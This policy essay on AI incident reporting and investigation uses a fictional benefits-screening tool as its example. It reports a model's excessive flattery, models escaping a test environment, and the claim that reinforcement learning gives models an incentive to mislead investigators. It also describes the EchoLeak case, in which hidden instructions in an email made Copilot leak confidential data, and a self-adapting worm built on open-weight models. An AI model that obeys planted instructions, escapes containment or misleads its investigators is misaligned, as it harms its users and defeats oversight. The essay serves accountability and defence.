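Frontier laws apply only above a threshold of computing power, so they miss small models with a lot of authority. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) want New York to consider how autonomously a system acts, where it is used and which tools it controls. They note that by early 2026 there were hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents were meant to run in unconstrained environments. Even if its model needed little computing power, the benefits tool would score high on these criteria because it can cut off a household's income without human review.

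Matias and Zhang also worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens on other people's machines. If the vendor had built its tool on an open-weight model, the model company would have no logs of the misread payslips, and reports would have to come from the vendor, the towns or the households.

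These criteria are harder to apply than a threshold of computing power, which is a single number, and they cover many organisations that have no compliance staff. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. Even so, someone who released a worm on purpose would not report it, so the owners of the infected devices would have to.

### One lead reporter, with duties on the others

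A duty that covers the whole supply chain gives each organisation a reason to wait for the others to report. Suppose the town, the vendor and the model company decide independently, and each would report an incident with a probability of 50% if it thought nobody else would. If they all kept to that probability, at least one would report 87.5% of the time. If each relied on the other two and its own probability fell to 20%, at least one would report only 49% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected if a single organisation had the duty.

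One remedy is to name a lead reporter by role before anything goes wrong. The town is a sensible choice for the first notice because it hears from the household. (EU law gives the lead to the provider, which understands the product better but learns of the harm later.) The vendor and the model company would each have to send logs by a deadline. If either knew of the incident and had not received a reference number for it within, say, five days, it would have to file the first notice itself. The lead reporter must not be presumed at fault, or towns will try to avoid the role.

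No rule of this kind helps if nobody knows which product was involved. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, propose three routes at once:

- Mandatory reports come from organisations that the law names, such as the vendor.
- Voluntary reports cover events outside the legal duty, such as a wrong flag that a caseworker caught in time.
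- Citizen reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups, so a household could report a stopped payment without knowing what had stopped it.

Each reporting route has weaknesses on its own. Dixon and Frase found that American healthcare, which relied heavily on voluntary reports, missed incidents and collected data that nobody could compare. They also cite evidence that places with mandatory reporting had higher reporting rates and fewer adverse events, though safety may already have been a higher priority there. Wei and Heim give an estimate that manufacturers legally required to report supply 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. But in a study of an emergency department, patients, families and risk managers identified incidents that the medical staff had not reported.

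Letting the public report incidents achieves little if people need legal knowledge to fill in the form. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's channel will be open to anyone, but a report must include the reasons the incident qualifies as a "critical safety incident". A household can describe what happened to its rent money, for example, but an official should decide which legal category the incident belongs to.

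### One submission and one number

Anyone who wants to report an AI failure may have to do it several times. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a different form for each company, and there was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

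Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. Reporters wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. For example, developers need to know a model's version and whether somebody used it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection. But most forms only have a field for the model's name.

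The FLARE-AI system tries to satisfy both groups. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the third answer is yes, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The system then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. It uses the affected model's name to identify which developers, security coordinators and incident databases should see the report. The reporter chooses among them, and one submission goes to all those selected. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, which protects reporters and avoids creating a store of unfixed flaws for hackers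 to steal.

This would suit a researcher who has found a flaw in three chatbots. It would suit the household less well, because the automatic routing starts from a model's name and the household knows only the council's website. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that pass along a supply chain. They also describe FLARE-AI as a coordination tool that does not file legally required reports. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws and helped to improve them, but nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

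A public office could route reports instead. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which Wei and Heim describe, takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the agencies responsible. Callers need only one telephone number. A similar office for AI failures could accept a report such as "the council stopped my benefit" and get the remaining details from the council.

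One report sent to four places can look like four incidents. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, the receiving authority assigns a number to the first report, and follow-up reports repeat it. Organisations in a supply chain should also pass the number on. The town would include it in its notice to the vendor, and the vendor in its questions to the model company. Two victims, or a victim and an unwitting culprit, may still report separately and get two numbers, as Hugging Face and OpenAI might have. The authority then has to link the numbers without deleting either, in case the match is wrong. For the benefits tool, it would keep 20 incident numbers and connect them under one case number, so it could count 20 households and one faulty rule.

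### Reports that admit what nobody knows

FLARE-AI's testers noticed problems including missing "unknown" options, and the team fixed them. The official EU template for the largest general-purpose models also allows for missing information. According to act legal, a provider that lacks some information at first must record that it is missing, then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

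"Unknown" can mean that nobody has looked, that somebody else has the answer, or that the evidence no longer exists. A useful form would distinguish these, because the first calls for an inquiry, the second calls for a request to whoever has the answer, and the third calls for neither. The form could also ask who would know and when to expect an answer, so that a company could not just tick "unknown" in every box.

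Dates need the same care. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" in the European Commission's template could mean either the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A town might restore a household's payment in February, but the vendor might not fix its rule until June. A reader who took February as the repair date would wrongly conclude that the other 19 towns were safe.

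A reporter can also state how confident they are in a suspected cause. "The vendor thinks it 70% likely that a back-payment caused the model's error" is more useful than a tick beside "model issue", and easier to correct later. The reporter should identify who made the estimate, because a vendor has an interest in blaming someone else's model.

### The data behind each kind of cause

Unknown causes stay unknown unless somebody keeps the right records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods for investigating human error to agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and databases. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups:

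- *System factors* come from how people built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions its developer gives it (the *system prompt*) and the *scaffolding*, which is the ordinary code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as a vague task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page containing hidden instructions.
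- *Cognitive errors* are failures in what the agent did with its information. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice wrongly. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent has a mind.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come last before the harm. The benefits tool is simpler than most agents, but the framework fits it quite well:

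| Kind of cause | Possible example in the benefits case | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The model trained on too few payslips with back-payments, or the vendor's code removed a label | System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation, records of changes, the code itself |
| Contextual factor | The payslip listed the back-payment unclearly, or the tool had permission to stop payments | The user's request, the documents the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, condition and errors |
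| Cognitive error | The model took a one-off sum for monthly income | The model's written reasoning, its answers and actions, and the time of each |

The model's reasoning, its actions and their timing can help identify system and contextual factors in an incident. Investigators should treat written reasoning with some caution, because it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. To re-run the incident, they need access to the exact model version and settings.

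Public information only partly explains EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot and that Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could infer from public sources that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and that Copilot had access to the inbox. They could not tell whether the model had misattributed the hidden instructions to the user or had correctly identified them as coming from someone else and followed them anyway. Misattribution would call for better ways to mark the source of each instruction, rather than the better training needed in the other case. Finding out which happened would require the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, which Microsoft did not publish.

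The framework can put causes from different companies in the same category. A gap in the training data and a label lost in the scaffolding are both system factors, though the first would be the model company's doing and the second the vendor's. This helps in an early report, because people can describe a cause without accusing anyone. Even within one company, a failure may have no single cause. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and said that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem. An outsider would need a full record of the changes to check this.

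#### Keeping logs without keeping everything

Ezell and colleagues propose that a report contain the exact version of the model and system, a description of the tools, and logs without personal details. The company would keep the complete logs in case investigators ask for them. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing most customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. Some business customers can arrange for Anthropic to store nothing. If a household complained 40 days after the payment stopped, a log kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted.

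Keeping everything for years would create a large archive of wages, addresses and family circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered identities from supposedly anonymous data, so removing names offers less protection than it seems to. They accept that privacy and traceability conflict, and that nobody can be sure in advance which details an investigator will need.

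A benefits office could reduce the conflict by keeping some records longer than others. Software versions, settings and the times of flags contain little personal information, so the office could keep them for years. It could delete payslips and the model's reasoning after a few months, unless someone had complained or the office had restored a payment. Dixon and Frase suggest a device like an aircraft's flight recorder that would capture the state of the system and its surroundings at the time of an incident. They expect companies to object that it could expose trade secrets or weaken security. Leaving the recorder with the company until an investigator asked for it would partly address that objection.

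#### Identifying an agent

Logs help only if people know whose logs to ask for. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing what happens downstream. NVIDIA's policy, for example, describes watermarks that let others recognise its models' output.

An agent could carry an identifier that websites record, much as a lorry carries a number plate. If the agent damaged a website, the site's owner could give the identifier to an authority, which would look up the operator. This would work when an agent makes a mistake, such as filling in the wrong government form. But an agent that was breaking into a website would probably leave off its identifier, and anyone running an open model could remove it. Operators therefore also need to log the traffic leaving their systems, so that they can check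 whether a reported attack came from them.

### Investigators with powers, and protection for reporters

Companies are poorly placed to investigate themselves, and authorities can't know in advance which facts will matter. Arnold and Llerena therefore want authorities to have investigative powers as well as a standard form. After the Hugging Face attack, they wanted to know how hard it had been to escape the test environment, what incentives the models had faced and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. A date and a short description, roughly what the state laws require, would not provide any of this information. Dixon and Frase propose a permanent, independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, modeled on the one that investigates transport accidents.

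Such an agency would need staff who understand the systems, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may not have them. If it borrowed experts from the industry, it would need the strict rules on conflicts of interest that Matias and Zhang recommend. They also argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators should therefore trust records the AI system could not have altered, such as the town's payment history, more than the system's own explanation of what it did.

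An agency that investigated only significant incidents would never look at the benefits tool, because one stopped payment is not significant enough. Repeated reports could also trigger an investigation, for example when three unconnected organisations report the same error in the same product.

#### What a safe harbour should cover

A *safe harbour* protects people or companies from some penalties if they report an incident. GovAI wants governments to try safe harbours, and Bastians and Herbosch call for stronger incentives to report voluntarily. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that a voluntary scheme could collect a deposit from developers when they join and return it in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

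Protecting vendors that report failures can make reporting cheaper than silence. Suppose a vendor that reports a failure will certainly be fined €1 million, while one that stays silent has a 10% chance of being found out and fined €5 million. Silence then has an expected cost of €0.5 million, half the cost of reporting. A safe harbour that cut the fine for reporting to €0.4 million would make reporting the cheaper choice.

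A broad safe harbour would reward wrongdoers. If it blocked claims for compensation, the households could not recover their losses from a vendor that reported the fault. A narrower rule could reduce fines for prompt and complete reports but leave compensation alone. As in aviation, it could exclude deliberate violations and crimes, and let authorities use the same facts if they came from other sources. Protection should also end if a company reports a fault and then fails to fix it. The case for protection is strongest for near misses. According to Wei and Heim, there is agreement in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

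A higher chance of discovery can also encourage companies to report, without granting them immunity. In the example, silence stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds 20%, because the expected fine then passes €1 million. Reports from towns and households would raise the chance, which is a good reason to make citizen reporting easy before offering companies generous protection. Citizen reporting also suits cases like this one, in which the victims can see the harm but not its cause.

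### A body that combines the reports

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub for the United States, where people could report failures, accidents and security breaches. In Britain, the think tank CLTR has complained that the government's technology department lacks a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Some British regulators collect reports in their own fields, but CLTR doubts that these reports will capture new kinds of harm.

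Dixon and Frase prefer a federated system, in which one authority would set the minimum information for every report and each agency could add questions for its own field. A transport regulator and a benefits regulator could then keep their own systems and still produce comparable records.

It matters who runs the central body. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that it fears will reflect badly on its own work. A body with no power to punish, like the NTSB, could not order a repair, but it could collect and compare the reports and pass each case to a named regulator with a deadline to reply. It would need legal permission, and Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of AI.

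Wide triggers, near misses and citizen reports could easily bury serious cases. Suppose the body receives 10,000 reports a month, of which 100 are serious, and software screens them first. If the software catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, staff have 585 reports to read, of which 90 are serious, and ten serious reports go unread. Adjusting the software to catch more serious reports would give staff more to read. Occasionally checking a random sample of the rejected reports would show roughly how many serious ones the software misses.

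Screening by severity would also fail in the benefits case, because each report describes one late payment and would rank low. The body needs a second way of sorting that disregards severity and groups reports of the same error in the same product from different places. Product names, version numbers and shared case numbers are worth recording mainly because they make this sorting possible.

### A sample report

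The example below is the second report from one of the 20 towns, after a fictional national AI incident office has matched it with the others. It repeats the entry for each contributing system and marks uncertain answers, two features borrowed from Sidhu and colleagues' template.

| Field | Entry | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and reporter | Incident 1042, second report; the town's benefits office is the lead reporter | Known |
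| Linked case | Case 88: the same error in 19 other towns | Known, from the incident office |
| Harm | One household received no housing benefit from 2 to 27 February and paid a €40 late-rent fee | Known |
| Product | The vendor's screening tool, version 4.2 | Known |
| Underlying model | The vendor has named the supplier but not the version | Version unknown; the supplier should have it |
| First contributor: the model | Read a one-off back-payment as monthly income | Known, from the vendor's log |
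| Second contributor: the vendor's tool | Turned the wrong estimate into a warning flag | Known |
| Third contributor: the town's system | Stopped the payment without human review | Known |
| Unresolved cause | The model may have trained on too few back-payments, or the vendor's code may have removed the word "arrears" before the model read the text | Unknown; the vendor thinks the first is 70% likely |
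| Evidence | The town is keeping the payslip, the flag and its settings history until the case closes | Known |
| Action so far | The town has paid the arrears and switched off the automatic stop | Known |
| Follow-up | The national AI incident office will obtain the model version, re-run the payslip by 30 April and send the result to all 20 towns | Planned |

The report has no field for fault, but it records who did what, so a court or an auditor could use it later. It also refers the unresolved question of cause to an office that can settle it. The office would run the same payslip through the same version of the model with and without the word "arrears". If the error appeared only without the word, the vendor's code would be the likely cause. If it appeared both times, the training data would become the leading explanation. If the supplier has retired that version by then, the office might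 have to record that nobody can determine the cause. Even then, the household would still have its money and the vendor could change its flagging rule.

### What the public reads

Most people would see only a summary, and its first sentence could be worded in several ways. "A vendor's tool wrongly stopped benefits for 20 households" presents one organisation as the actor. "A model error, a flagging rule and the settings in 20 towns contributed to 20 stopped payments" is more complete but much easier to forget.

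The experiments on close-knit groups and company boards give some reason to expect that the first version would hold readers' attention better. But this is an inference, because none of those experiments used incident reports or measured attention. However, other experiments found that people treated groups and individuals alike.

The first version could also mislead. A town that had bought a rival tool built on the same model would think itself safe, and the 20 towns might replace the vendor but keep stopping payments automatically. If the model turned out to be mainly at fault, the vendor would have lost business because of someone else's error. Complete anonymity would avoid this unfairness, but a warning that doesn't name the product is of little use to the product's users.

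A summary could instead open with the harm and the product, then give each organisation's part in a sentence: "Twenty households lost benefit payments after a screening tool misread their payslips. The vendor's tool flagged the households, and the towns' systems stopped the payments without human review. Investigators do not yet know why the tool misread the payslips." Researchers could test this wording against the other two by sending each benefits office one of the three versions at random and comparing how many offices in each group checked their own files.
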